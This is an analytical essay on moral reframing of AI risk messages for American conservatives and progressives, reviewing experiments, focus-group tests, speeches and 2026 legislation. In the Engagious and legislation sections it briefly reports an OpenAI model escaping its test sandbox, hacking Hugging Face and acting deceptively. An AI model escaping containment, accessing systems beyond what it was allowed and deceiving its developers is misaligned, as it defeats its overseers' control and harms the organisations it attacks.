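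The next two studies suggested that the stakes of the task matter. Among 417 people who rated 27 tasks, conservatives trusted AI slightly less than liberals did with serious tasks, such as flying a plane, but about as much with trivial ones, such as recommending films. In the third study, with 502 people, conservatives saw more risk than liberals in an AI that drives a car, but not in one that recommends music. Castelo and Ward explain this by citing research in which conservatives react more strongly to threats. Their own evidence is correlational, and political views explained only a small part of the variation in trust.

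If they are right, conservatives should be receptive to warnings about superintelligence, since few technologies could have graver consequences. But in polls, Republicans' concern about AI has fallen since 2023 while Democrats' has grown. A stable psychological trait cannot easily explain such a quick reversal, so the pattern of 2021 may no longer hold.

The last two studies tested moral reframing. In Study 4, participants read a text of about 200 words in favour of using AI in healthcare. One version, based on purity, argued that AI would reduce the number of diseased and infected people. The other, based on fairness, argued that AI would give people more equal access to good care. The researchers took the idea from the Affordable Care Act experiment, where a similar purity argument had shifted conservatives' views.

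Study 5 was a second attempt, aimed only at conservatives. The reframed text, now about 150 words long, combined three appeals: AI would reduce disease, technological innovation was the American way, and keeping all Americans healthy was a patriotic duty. The comparison text appealed to fairness and care. After the researchers excluded people who had finished too quickly to have read the text properly, 188 conservatives remained.

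| Comparison | People | Support after purity or conservative text | Support after fairness or liberal text | Smallest effect the test could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 4, conservatives | 54 | 6.76 | 6.51 | 0.78 standard deviations |
| Study 4, liberals | 250 | 7.07 | 7.90 | 0.36 |
| Study 5, conservatives | 188 | 6.23 | 6.26 | 0.41 |

Neither text worked better among conservatives. Among liberals in Study 4, support was 0.83 points lower after the purity text than after the fairness text, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation. Castelo and Ward did not include a neutral text, so the purity text may have lowered liberals' support, or the fairness text may have raised it. For the same reason, it is unclear whether either text changed conservatives' minds.

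The last column shows how much these failures can tell us. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists. With two groups of equal size, the smallest effect that meets this standard is approximately

d = 2.8 × √(2/n)

where n is the number of people in each group and d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84, from the 80% chance of detection. If the 54 conservatives in Study 4 split evenly, n is 27 and d comes to 0.76, which a correction for small samples raises to 0.78. That is about 1.5 points on the scale in the table, six times the difference the researchers observed. This comparison therefore tells us almost nothing about whether purity arguments work on conservatives.

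Study 5 is more informative. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about -0.3 to 0.3 standard deviations, so a large benefit from the conservative text is unlikely, but a small one is possible. In *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) planned two of their own studies to detect an effect of 0.18, based on an earlier experiment by Voelkel and colleagues. Study 5 would have detected a true effect of that size less than a quarter of the time.

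Castelo and Ward suggest that the same text might work better if it came from a trusted conservative source. They also point out that conservatives may distrust AI because they see the companies that make it as liberal. If so, an argument about purity or patriotism would fail because it doesn't address the reason for their distrust.

The result may not apply to appeals about AI risk. Wary readers have to give up their caution to accept a text in favour of medical AI, whereas a warning is consistent with it. On the other hand, better healthcare is easy to picture, while accepting a claim about superintelligence means believing in something that has not happened. Study 5 still gives some reason to doubt that patriotic phrases alone will change what conservatives think about AI.

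### Moral arguments against a technology

Kodapanakkal and colleagues tested arguments against AI systems in three experiments with Americans, which brings their work closer to AI risk. The first experiment, with 2,151 participants, concerned crime surveillance technology. The other two, with 1,590 and 1,015 participants, concerned algorithms that help employers decide whom to hire.

In the first two experiments, participants read a neutral description of the technology and said how much they supported it. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned each person a text to read. Some read the neutral description again. Others read a moral argument that the technology harmed people or, depending on the experiment, violated their liberty or treated them unfairly. Another group read a practical argument that it was expensive and inefficient. The third experiment used the same texts as the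 second but had only one session.

Both kinds of argument lowered support for the technology compared with the neutral text, the moral arguments by 0.42 to 0.78 standard deviations and the practical arguments by 0.43 to 0.67. Within each experiment, the two were about equally persuasive. These effects are larger than most in moral reframing research, perhaps because few people had firm views on hiring algorithms beforehand.

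The moral and practical arguments also differed in their effect on what psychologists call moralization, the process by which people come to hold an attitude as a matter of right and wrong. The researchers asked people how far their position was connected to their core moral beliefs and to their ideas of fundamental right and wrong. Moral arguments strengthened this connection by 0.16 to 0.55 standard deviations. Practical arguments weakened it by 0.10 to 0.20, although in the first experiment the change was small enough to be due to chance.

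Moralization matters because people resist compromise on what they see as a question of right and wrong. The third experiment tested this in several ways. In one, participants rated two candidates for mayor who shared their view of the hiring algorithm. One candidate would vote against any proposal that didn't fit that view, and the other would negotiate. People who had read the moral argument rated the uncompromising candidate more favourably than people who had read either of the other texts, but they rated the candidate who would negotiate no less favourably. Questions about working with an uncompromising or a flexible manager gave mixed results.

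The researchers also had participants play a game for real money. They told each participant that their partner held the opposite view, and asked them to choose one of six policies, from full use of the algorithm to none. Each policy split the money differently, and the two reached a deal only if they picked the same one. People who had read the moral argument offered their partner a smaller share than people who had read the neutral text. The difference was small (0.16 standard deviations), but it appeared in a decision with money at stake as well as in opinions.

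Whether an advocate should want people to hold moralized attitudes about AI depends on her goal. Research that Kodapanakkal and colleagues cite links such attitudes to political engagement and collective action. A group campaigning for a ban on superintelligence may want supporters who refuse to compromise. A senator trying to pass a law on safety testing needs votes from people who would prefer a weaker law and people who would prefer a ban, and moral conviction could make both groups harder to win over.

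In the second and third experiments, moral arguments made people angrier and more disgusted than the neutral text did, while practical arguments did not. Disgust was associated with stronger moral conviction in both experiments, anger in one, and fear in neither. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a frightening story about a machine could alarm people without making AI a moral issue for them. A story about a company that knowingly risks other people's lives would probably do more to make it one, because it gives the audience someone to blame.

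These experiments compare moral with practical language and do not show whether matching the reader's values helps. Kodapanakkal and colleagues chose their sample sizes with moral reframing in mind, but their main results are averages over all readers, regardless of their values. The results still suggest to AI risk advocates that a plain argument that a system is unreliable and costly may persuade as many people as a moral one, and leave them more willing to compromise.

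### Naming a different harm

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend another change to the usual appeal, which is to talk to the public less about extinction and more about jobs and children. This changes the harm the speaker describes rather than the value the argument rests on, so it is not strictly moral reframing. In practice the two overlap, because an argument about children will appeal to different concerns from one about weapons.

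Researchers tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (the risk that AI could destroy humanity). In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. The researchers counted these choices to rank the messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly, as they often do on ordinary scales.

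Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, which also gave the most consistent results. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest success and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about existential risk came last. In their abstract, Trippenbach and colleagues describe existential risk as the worst theme in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

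Because people had to choose between messages, the one ranked last may still have persuaded many of them. The survey did not measure attitudes before and after people saw the messages, and it had no control group. It also asked which message would make people act, for example by signing a petition, but did not check whether they did. One reason for caution about their answers is that people in the researchers' own focus groups cared deeply about jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected the problem with politics.

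Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why existential risk did poorly as a message: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. All three are plausible, but a ranking of messages cannot show which of them explains the result, or whether people found the claim less believable.

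Concern about jobs also may not lead to the policies that AI risk advocates want. Trippenbach and colleagues expect it to create demand for regulation that would reduce the larger dangers too. But workers who fear for their jobs might ask for retraining, unemployment pay or limits on automation, and a company could accept all of these and still build superintelligence. Parents might be satisfied with rules for children's chatbots. Advocates who lead with these harms still have to explain why they are a reason to control the most powerful systems. It is a separate question whether leading with them is honest when the advocates are mainly worried about something else.

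### Executives' warnings and a real incident

Engagious, an opinion research firm, tested longer messages on conservatives and liberals using dial tests, in which people turn a dial as they listen to a script to show how they feel about it from moment to moment. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in late July and in August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

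The first script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all head AI companies, to make catastrophe believable. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not, even though Musk is popular with many of them. Engagious does not explain the difference. Conservatives may distrust the companies, as Castelo and Ward suggest, or may suspect that an executive who calls his product dangerous is advertising how powerful it is.

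For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of an incident that July. An OpenAI model had escaped the isolated environment in which the company was testing it. It hacked other organizations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models online, and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a sizeable persuasive effect and that dangers that had looked like conjecture in the first round now seemed real. It does not report the size of the effect separately for conservatives and liberals.

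Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of harm that has already happened, because people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. In 2025, advocates had few examples of an AI system escaping control, but by August 2026 they had a vivid one. The low ranking of existential risk may therefore be out of date, at least for messages long enough to tell the story.

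Engagious recommends a sequence that worked with men and women of both ideologies. The speaker starts with problems that people already recognize, such as data centres, lost jobs and harm to children. She then describes the Hugging Face incident, moves on to future catastrophes, and ends with specific rules, including government testing, mandatory incident reporting, an emergency "kill switch" and stronger export controls on AI chips.

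The groups still differed. Conservatives accepted government regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Liberals liked the measures too, but some feared that companies would ignore them or that the government would enforce them badly. Conservatives worried more about China. Some conservative men feared that American rules would not bind the Chinese, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement. This is surprising because about 6 in 10 Republicans in the Fox News poll preferred to act alone. Perhaps the word "binding" eased the men's worry about China, or perhaps they answered differently after hearing a long case for AI safety.

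Participants in the first round supported the six policies Engagious proposed whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. If that holds in the wider public, advocates of those policies may not need to convince anyone that AI could destroy humanity. They would still need to do so for a policy that demands greater sacrifices, such as a halt to the most advanced research.

These findings deserve less weight than experimental results would. There was no control group, and Engagious changed several things between the rounds. The second script added the incident, acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is dehumanizing. News coverage had also changed. Any of these changes could have contributed to the better response. Engagious does not disclose which client paid for the research, how many people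 took part or what their dial scores were. The research was plainly meant to find the best case for regulation, since Engagious calls the script for regulation "pro-safety" and the script against it "opposition".

Even if the result is sound, it is not evidence for moral reframing, because the second script persuaded both sides with the same story and mainly added a fact. The result suggests that some conservatives who seemed unmoved by AI risk may have lacked a reason to believe in it, and that no moral language would have given them one.

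### An experiment that could answer the question

Castelo and Ward randomized moral frames, but they argued for AI and had no neutral text for comparison. Kodapanakkal and colleagues had a neutral text but focused on the average reader. Trippenbach and colleagues varied the harm described, and Engagious did not randomize. An experiment on moral reframing of AI risk would need to randomize moral frames while keeping the harm the same, include a neutral text, and compare how different audiences respond.

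Researchers could recruit conservatives, liberals and religious believers, and randomly give each person one of five texts. One would be on an unrelated subject. Another would give a plain account of how people could lose control of a superintelligence and propose a specific policy. The other three would contain the same account and policy, but argue for them from care, loyalty or reverence. Comparing conservatives' responses to the loyalty text and the plain account would show how much more persuasive they find the argument from loyalty. Comparing responses to the plain account and the unrelated text would show how much the facts persuade people without a moral argument.

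All the texts about AI would have to describe the same danger. If the loyalty version mentioned China and the others did not, a difference in support could come from fear of China. The researchers should also write several versions of each argument and test them beforehand on separate members of each audience.

Most people already say that AI should stay under human control, so the study should measure opinion on a question that divides the parties. An international treaty is a good choice, since about 6 in 10 Republicans prefer that the United States act alone. The researchers should also ask how AI ranks against other problems, measure moral conviction and willingness to compromise, and give participants a chance to act, such as by writing to their representative. A second survey some weeks later, after participants have read an opponent's reply, would show whether any change lasts.

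Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.18 standard deviations, each group needs about 480 people. Five texts and three audiences make 15 groups, or roughly 7,300 people. To show that a frame works better on conservatives than on liberals by the same margin, the researchers would need about twice as many people in each group, because they would be comparing two uncertain effects. They could also vary the named author, for example a pastor or a software engineer, to separate the effect of the text from the effect of who wrote it, but testing every text with each author would multiply the number of groups.

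## How has AI risk been presented to conservatives?

Advocates have usually presented AI risk to American conservatives as a threat to the nation or to traditional ways of life, but they have recommended opposite policies. In 2024, one company told Republicans that the United States should fund research to make advanced AI safe without slowing AI development. In 2025, a psychologist told a conservative conference that the world should stop trying to build superintelligence. Many conservatives also had their own objections to the AI industry, and some support laws that AI risk advocates also want.

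### AE Studio's pitch to Republican lawmakers

*Making a conservative case for alignment* appeared in November 2024, soon after Donald Trump won the presidential election. AE Studio wrote it to tell people who already worried about AI how the company had been talking to Republican lawmakers and their staff in the preceding months.

The post begins by arguing that conservatives want to preserve the institutions and achievements they have inherited, and that alignment research aims to keep powerful AI tied to human values. AE Studio invokes respect for tradition as the value, makes the factual claim that AI could escape human control and destroy what earlier generations built, and proposes support for alignment research as the policy. This is a clear case of moral reframing. The argument leaves the choice of policy fairly open, since a person who wants to preserve civilization could equally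 well support a ban.

AE Studio's next argument appeals to pride in American leadership and is more restrictive. AE Studio claims that alignment research can make AI more useful as well as safer, and that spending on it therefore helps the country stay ahead. The post cites the Space Race and the Manhattan Project as examples of concentrated research that served both science and security. It recommends a public and private research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, with light regulation and no slowdown.

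This argument depends on the "alignment tax", researchers' term for the performance or money that developers give up to make a system safe. The tax is negative if the methods that make a system safe also make it work better. AE Studio acknowledges that many of its ideas are more plausible if negative taxes exist, and predicts that a Republican government would not tolerate a large positive one. If the tax is large, a lawmaker who cares mainly about American leadership has a reason to skip safety measures.

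The argument about China appeals to loyalty and national security. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. AE Studio claims that an AGI with the wrong goals would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese AGI would, so building AGI first would do Americans little good unless they can control it. It recommends leading in both capability and safety. It also suggests that China's government fears losing control of AI, and that authoritarian leaders respond better to strength than to accommodation.

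This plan works only if the United States solves alignment before anyone builds AGI, and a race leaves less time to do so. One commenter mocked the idea with a dialogue about two drivers playing chicken, in which one keeps making his car faster because he is sure he can steer away in time. Another commenter pointed out that Republican presidents can make agreements with rivals when it serves American interests, as Ronald Reagan did with the Soviet Union.

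In its meetings with lawmakers, AE Studio explained the technology before recommending any policy. It described how little anyone understands about how AI models work internally, as well as security weaknesses at AI companies and Chinese theft of their technology. AE Studio reports that once lawmakers understood this, they began to suggest solutions themselves, such as more money for the government's AI Safety Institute. These are the company's own impressions, and it does not say how many lawmakers it met or what they did afterwards. The technical explanation might have had the same effect without any conservative language.

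AE Studio also had a stake in the outcome. It acknowledges in a footnote that it does the kind of unconventional alignment research it wanted the government to fund. It had hesitated to lobby for this research until people advised it to be more direct. It warns other advocates not to pretend to be conservative and asks for more genuine conservatives to explain AI to lawmakers.

### Geoffrey Miller's talk to national conservatives

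In September 2025 Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, spoke at the National Conservatism conference in Washington. About 1,200 people had registered, including many Trump administration staff. He published the text as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025), and explained that he had tried to start from his audience's existing beliefs and values. He introduced himself as a conservative, a patriot and a parent.

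Miller began with extinction and put the chance that superintelligence would doom humanity at well over 50%. But he had found that many people thought this danger too speculative or distant, so he spent most of the talk on what superintelligence would do to conservatives' way of life even if everyone survived.

| What superintelligence would ruin | Value invoked | Factual claim about AI |
|---|---|---|
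| Survival | Care for human life | Nobody can understand or control a superintelligence, and it would probably kill everyone |
| Education | A community's right to pass on its beliefs | AI tutors would teach children the secular, left-wing values of the companies that train them |
| Work | Self-reliance and loyalty to family and nation | Superintelligence would take every job and leave every family on welfare |
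| Marriage | Sexual restraint and family duty | AI partners would be so attractive that young people would lose interest in marrying each other |
| Religion | Reverence for God | AI developers have replaced faith with the hope of building a god |

Miller compared AI to immigration in the argument about work. He told an audience that wanted stronger borders that the country also had "digital borders", and that AI companies were letting in beings that would take Americans' jobs without assimilating or sharing their faith. He said listeners who worried about immigrants' birth rates should consider how quickly an AI can copy itself. The comparison appeals to a fear his listeners already had, and its strength depends on how closely software resembles a foreign population.

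Miller used each of the five arguments to call for a worldwide halt to developing superintelligence, enforced through strict regulation and treaties. He also wanted people to call superintelligence evil and to treat its developers as "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith".

The arguments about education, work and marriage do not depend on humans losing control of AI, so they are easier to believe, especially since students already cheat with chatbots and some people already have AI companions. But they give weaker support to a ban. For example, a company could answer the complaint about education by selling an AI tutor with conservative values and keep trying to build superintelligence. Miller accepts that some AI is good for family life. He advises a company that uses AI to match people who want marriage and children, and he distinguishes this limited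 use from superintelligence.

Miller also answered the objection that China will build superintelligence if America does not. He argued that the race would be disastrous for both countries and that only the superintelligence would win. In his view, once both governments understood this, neither would be tempted to break a worldwide ban.

A simple calculation shows how much this conclusion depends on what each government believes. Suppose a government thinks it has probability p of keeping control of a superintelligence it builds in secret. Success would be worth V to it, and a catastrophe would cost it D. If its rival obeys the ban, the expected gain from cheating is

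pV − (1 − p)D

A government would expect to lose by cheating if it thought its chance of keeping control was below one half and a catastrophe would be at least as bad as success would be good. This is roughly how Miller sees it. But a government might put its chance of keeping control at 95% and consider a catastrophe ten times as bad as success is good. If V is the value of success, its expected gain is 0.95V − 0.5V, or 0.45V, so it has a reason to cheat. Miller's ban would therefore need both governments to be nearly as pessimistic as he is, or inspectors good enough to catch one that isn't.

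### The objection that Miller demonised developers

Miller posted his talk on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI risk discuss it. Kaj Sotala, who has written about AI risk for many years, replied that he had expected to approve of the talk because he liked the idea of appealing to conservatives in their own language. But he thought much of it demonised people who build AI, including many in the AI safety community, instead of looking for common ground. Miller had accused several groups of putting AI in the place of religion, including "rationalists", the community that uses LessWrong. Sotala expected sympathetic listeners to discount the opinions of the people who had done the most work on AI safety and governance.

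Miller answered that regulation and treaties would not be enough to stop reckless development, and that moral stigma was the main social power its opponents had. He had no hope that technical safety research would slow the industry, and thought companies often used it to look responsible.

Sotala accepted that stigma might be a sensible strategy, but he worried that if conservatives attacked AI as a liberal project, liberals might decide to support it. Miller said he would use other arguments with liberals, such as the wealth gap between future AI trillionaires and everyone else. Sotala agreed with tailoring arguments to an audience, but thought Miller could do it with fewer stereotypes. He doubted, for instance, that the big AI companies in general wanted their customers' closest relationships to be with AI, since several had trained their chatbots to refuse sexual role-play. After another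 reader mentioned Meta's plans for AI companions, he conceded that the description might fit two companies. A different critic questioned whether Miller shared the fears he was appealing to.

Stigma may well help a campaign for a total ban. In the experiments by Kodapanakkal and colleagues, moral arguments against a technology made people angrier and less willing to compromise, which is close to what Miller wants. But Sotala is probably right about expertise, because governments enforcing a ban would need people who can define superintelligence, judge how close a company is to building it and inspect laboratories. Many such people belong to the community Miller criticised, and his listeners would have to trust them.

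Miller considered the talk a success because it led to good questions and to interest from conservative media. That is evidence of interest, but nobody measured whether the talk changed anyone's mind.

### When a frame brings a policy with it

AE Studio and Miller both describe AI beyond human control as a threat to what conservatives value, but they recommend opposite policies. They disagree about the facts, specifically whether researchers can solve alignment in time and whether a country would gain anything by reaching superintelligence first.

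Framing still affects the choice of policy because some frames take one of these facts for granted. Describing AI as a contest between nations assumes that somebody can win it, and a listener who accepts this will find it hard to support a worldwide halt. Speeches and interviews in September 2026 showed that the same rivalry can support several other policies. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) quotes Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who hosts a popular podcast. *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), from the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, describes the plans of another Republican, Representative Jay Obernolte, for federal AI standards.

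| Speaker | Claim about national rivalry | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| AE Studio | An AI with the wrong goals threatens American sovereignty as much as a Chinese AI | Lead in both capability and safety |
| Miller | Both countries would lose to the machine | A worldwide ban |
| Johnson | China would overtake America during a moratorium | No moratorium, with companies responsible for safety |
| Bannon | Chips, technology and knowledge should not pass between the two countries | Strict controls on exchange, and no Chinese nationals in American AI laboratories |
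| Obernolte | Federal standards would help America keep its lead | National rules for AI, with $100 million a year for a federal centre to develop and test them |

This makes the frame risky for anyone who wants AI development to slow down, because opponents of regulation can use it in a simpler form. The stated reason for an executive order against state AI laws was that companies had to be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win, according to SAN's *Conservative group pushes Trump to ditch Big Tech over AI concerns*. Doescher (2026) takes the same side in *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough*, published in the conservative Washington Examiner. AE Studio needs its listeners to accept both that America must lead and that leading requires alignment, but they can easily accept the first claim and ignore the second.

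Some conservatives reject the idea of racing China on AI. At the conference where Miller spoke, Michael Toscano, who works on family policy, complained that those who argue for beating China are asking Americans to give up a happier future for their children and grandchildren.

### Conservatives with reasons of their own

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, spoke at the same conference on 4 September 2025. He began with the legend of Gilgamesh, a king who found a plant that restored youth but lost it to a serpent. Hawley took the story to mean that people are creatures rather than gods, and that their frailty is part of their dignity. He accused AI's most enthusiastic supporters of transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. He argued that this belief shows contempt for ordinary people who make their living by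 physical work, and that the American republic depends on those people's worth and liberty.

Hawley's proposals followed from these concerns. He wanted only humans to drive vehicles, enter into contracts or advise on critical medical treatment. He wanted to let people sue companies that use their data, and to make companies report each time they replace a worker with a machine. He also wanted to protect children who use chatbots, let states pass their own AI laws, and have the government inspect the most advanced AI systems. Hawley mentioned superintelligence only as something that transhumanists pursue, and never warned that AI could kill everyone.

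Hawley's speech probably does not count as moral reframing, because many people at the conference already connected faith, family and work with their distrust of technology companies. A sincere speaker can reframe an argument, since the definition concerns the link between the values and the position, not the speaker's motives. But Hawley was making his own case rather than finding conservative reasons for someone else's. His speech was ordinary conservative advocacy to fellow conservatives, and it overlapped with AI risk appeals mainly in its call for government inspection.

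A bill that Hawley sponsors with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal is closer to what AI risk advocates want. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) describes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about their most advanced models before releasing them. The department would then judge how likely various disasters were. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, the department could nationalise the technology if it thought the danger was great enough.

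Yet Hawley does not rest his case on extinction. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, he said he did not know whether AI was an existential threat, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He complained that executives talked about the end of the world while avoiding responsibility for the harm their products cause. He proposed making companies liable if they recklessly design AI agents (systems that act without constant human direction), on the principle that "if you break it, you pay for it". Many conservatives would recognise this principle as personal responsibility, and they could accept it without holding any view on superintelligence.

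Bannon was making his own case before Miller's talk. Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025) reports that by June 2025 he was calling the heads of AI companies horsemen of the apocalypse. He accused them of seeking eternal life, money and power because they did not believe in the principles of the "Judeo-Christian West".

Conservative arguments had their clearest effect on policy that summer, when Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws. House Republicans had passed the ban as part of a large budget bill, and Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes the revolt that followed. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said the ban violated states' rights. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected that it would undo a new law protecting children. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other governors wrote to defend the states' power to protect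 their citizens.

Republicans had enough votes in the Senate to pass the ban without any Democrats, but Hawley and several other Republican senators rebelled. A compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years also collapsed, after Bannon and others complained to one of the senators negotiating it. Democrats and unions opposed the ban too, but the Republican rebels were essential to its defeat. The rebels cited federalism and children's safety, so their success does not show that conservatives had accepted the case for AI risk.

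### Conservative statements in 2026 and what followed

Some conservatives had endorsed a stronger position by then. In October 2025 Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public supported it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, organised the statement. Senior White House officials were dismissing fears about superintelligence at the time.

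The main conservative appeal of 2026 was more moderate. That spring, a group called Humans First published an open letter asking Trump to require that the government test and approve powerful AI models before release. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Bannon, Toscano and dozens of pastors and local activists among the signatories. Miller and a representative of the Future of Life Institute also signed, so by then AI risk advocates and populist conservatives were supporting the same text.

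The letter appealed to national pride and distrust of elites, saying America had not become great by letting "unelected elites" experiment on the public. It claimed that AI models could help people design biological weapons or break into critical infrastructure, and compared the testing it wanted with existing controls on aircraft and nuclear material. Amy Kremer, who leads Humans First, said the government regulates a ham sandwich from a street stall more than it regulates AI.

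Trump did not meet the letter's main demand. On 21 May he called off the signing of an order that relied on voluntary controls, according to The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI, some in MAGA world fret*. In early June he signed an order under which companies can share advanced models with the government for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* adds that the administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release.

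Republicans in Congress became more active after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes several bills with sponsors from both parties:

- Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act. It would require audits of AI developers and let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".
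- Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require companies to keep a way of shutting down their advanced systems.
- Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, announced a bill to develop methods for finding and controlling AI agents. They cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason for it.

In September a researcher left the AI company Anthropic and warned that the industry was building systems it would not be able to control. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes a burst of new proposals that week. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress on AI. Senator Ted Cruz, who had strongly supported the ban on state AI laws a year earlier, called the danger "scary stuff". Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare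 bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI bill. Nicastro (2026), in *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, wrote in the American Conservative that the need for a political response was becoming more urgent.

Bannon spoke that month at a meeting organised by the Future of Life Institute, straight after the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. He said that he and his allies were "not doomers", but would not give AI companies a free hand. But Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", and Johnson argued against rushing to regulate, as WKAR reports.

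The hack, the resignation and warnings from the heads of AI companies came within about ten weeks, shortly before an election in which many voters were worried about AI and data centres. These events alarmed Democrats as well as Republicans, so they explain the sudden interest in both parties better than appeals to conservatives do. Lawler and Gottheimer also named one of the events as a reason for their bill. Those appeals to conservatives may have prepared some Republicans to respond as they did, but the sequence of events can't show whether this happened.

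Democrats won majorities in both houses in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Moran became one of three leaders of a new House AI safety caucus, which aims to reduce AI's dangers without giving up American leadership. Trahan was preparing a stricter version of the Frontier Act, which Obernolte had not yet agreed to support.

Johnson and the House Democratic leader both supported adding AI chip export limits to that year's defence bill. The limits fit the national-rivalry frame because they restrict China and leave American companies free to build more powerful AI. But the framing does not fully explain their support, since a scandal involving Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had just increased the pressure for tighter controls.

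## How has AI risk been presented to progressives, and to both sides at once?

Advocates have usually presented AI risk to American progressives as a problem of corporate power. They argue that a handful of very rich people are making decisions about AI that could deprive everyone else of their jobs, their privacy and possibly their lives. The argument gives progressives a reason to want public control over AI companies, but it doesn't show that AI could escape human control. In the 2026 elections, a network of campaign groups that wants safety rules for AI backed candidates from both parties, and some of its advertisements never mentioned AI.

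### Kamala Harris and the word "existential"

On 1 November 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the American embassy in London, a day before she joined an international summit on AI safety. According to the transcript, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she began with cyberattacks and biological weapons made with the help of AI. She said people call these threats existential because they could endanger humanity's existence.

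She then asked whether other harms were also existential for the people who suffer them. Her examples included an old man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition.

Harris appealed to fairness and to care for the vulnerable, but she also changed the meaning of "existential". She wanted "AI safety" to cover the whole range of harms, from those that threaten humanity to those that threaten one person. A faulty algorithm can ruin a man's life, but that is not evidence that a future AI could kill everyone, and Harris did not claim it was.

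Harris did something close to moral reframing in reverse. She used the vocabulary of a fear that the summit already treated as urgent to win attention for harms that progressives already cared about. Even the catastrophes she named would be caused by people using AI as a weapon. She did not mention a superintelligence acting against human wishes.

Her policies covered both kinds of harm. She announced an AI Safety Institute to set testing standards and a programme for reporting unsafe uses of AI in hospitals. A single agency can work on both kinds of harm, but a test for racial bias won't show whether a model can help design a virus, so someone still has to decide which tests to fund.

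### Bernie Sanders on jobs, ownership and control

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, has since made a longer and more radical case. He has campaigned against billionaires for decades, so he is arguing in his own terms, much as Hawley did with conservatives.

In October 2025 Sanders's committee staff published *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), which estimated that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. The estimate came from a ChatGPT-based analysis, according to Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025), so it deserves little weight as a forecast. Sanders repeated it in his Guardian article *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, and said the losses could include the jobs of 40% of registered nurses and 89% of fast-food workers.

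The Guardian article is a series of questions. Sanders first asked who should be in charge of AI, and named Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and other billionaires. He then asked about jobs, democracy, friendship, the environment and war before asking whether humans could lose control of the planet. His Wall Street Journal article, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, also left extinction until late. It called for a halt to new data centres until the country had strong safeguards. A reader could support that halt because of her electricity bill and ignore the paragraph on extinction.

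Sanders bases his argument for public ownership on fairness. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, for the New York Times, he wrote that companies had built AI from the books, art, code and conversations of millions of people, mostly without permission or payment, and that the public should therefore share the wealth. His bill of June 2026 would make the largest AI companies hand over half their stock to a public fund, and a commission would use the voting shares to block harmful decisions. His office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, put the first annual dividend at 5%, or more than $1,000 for everyone in America.

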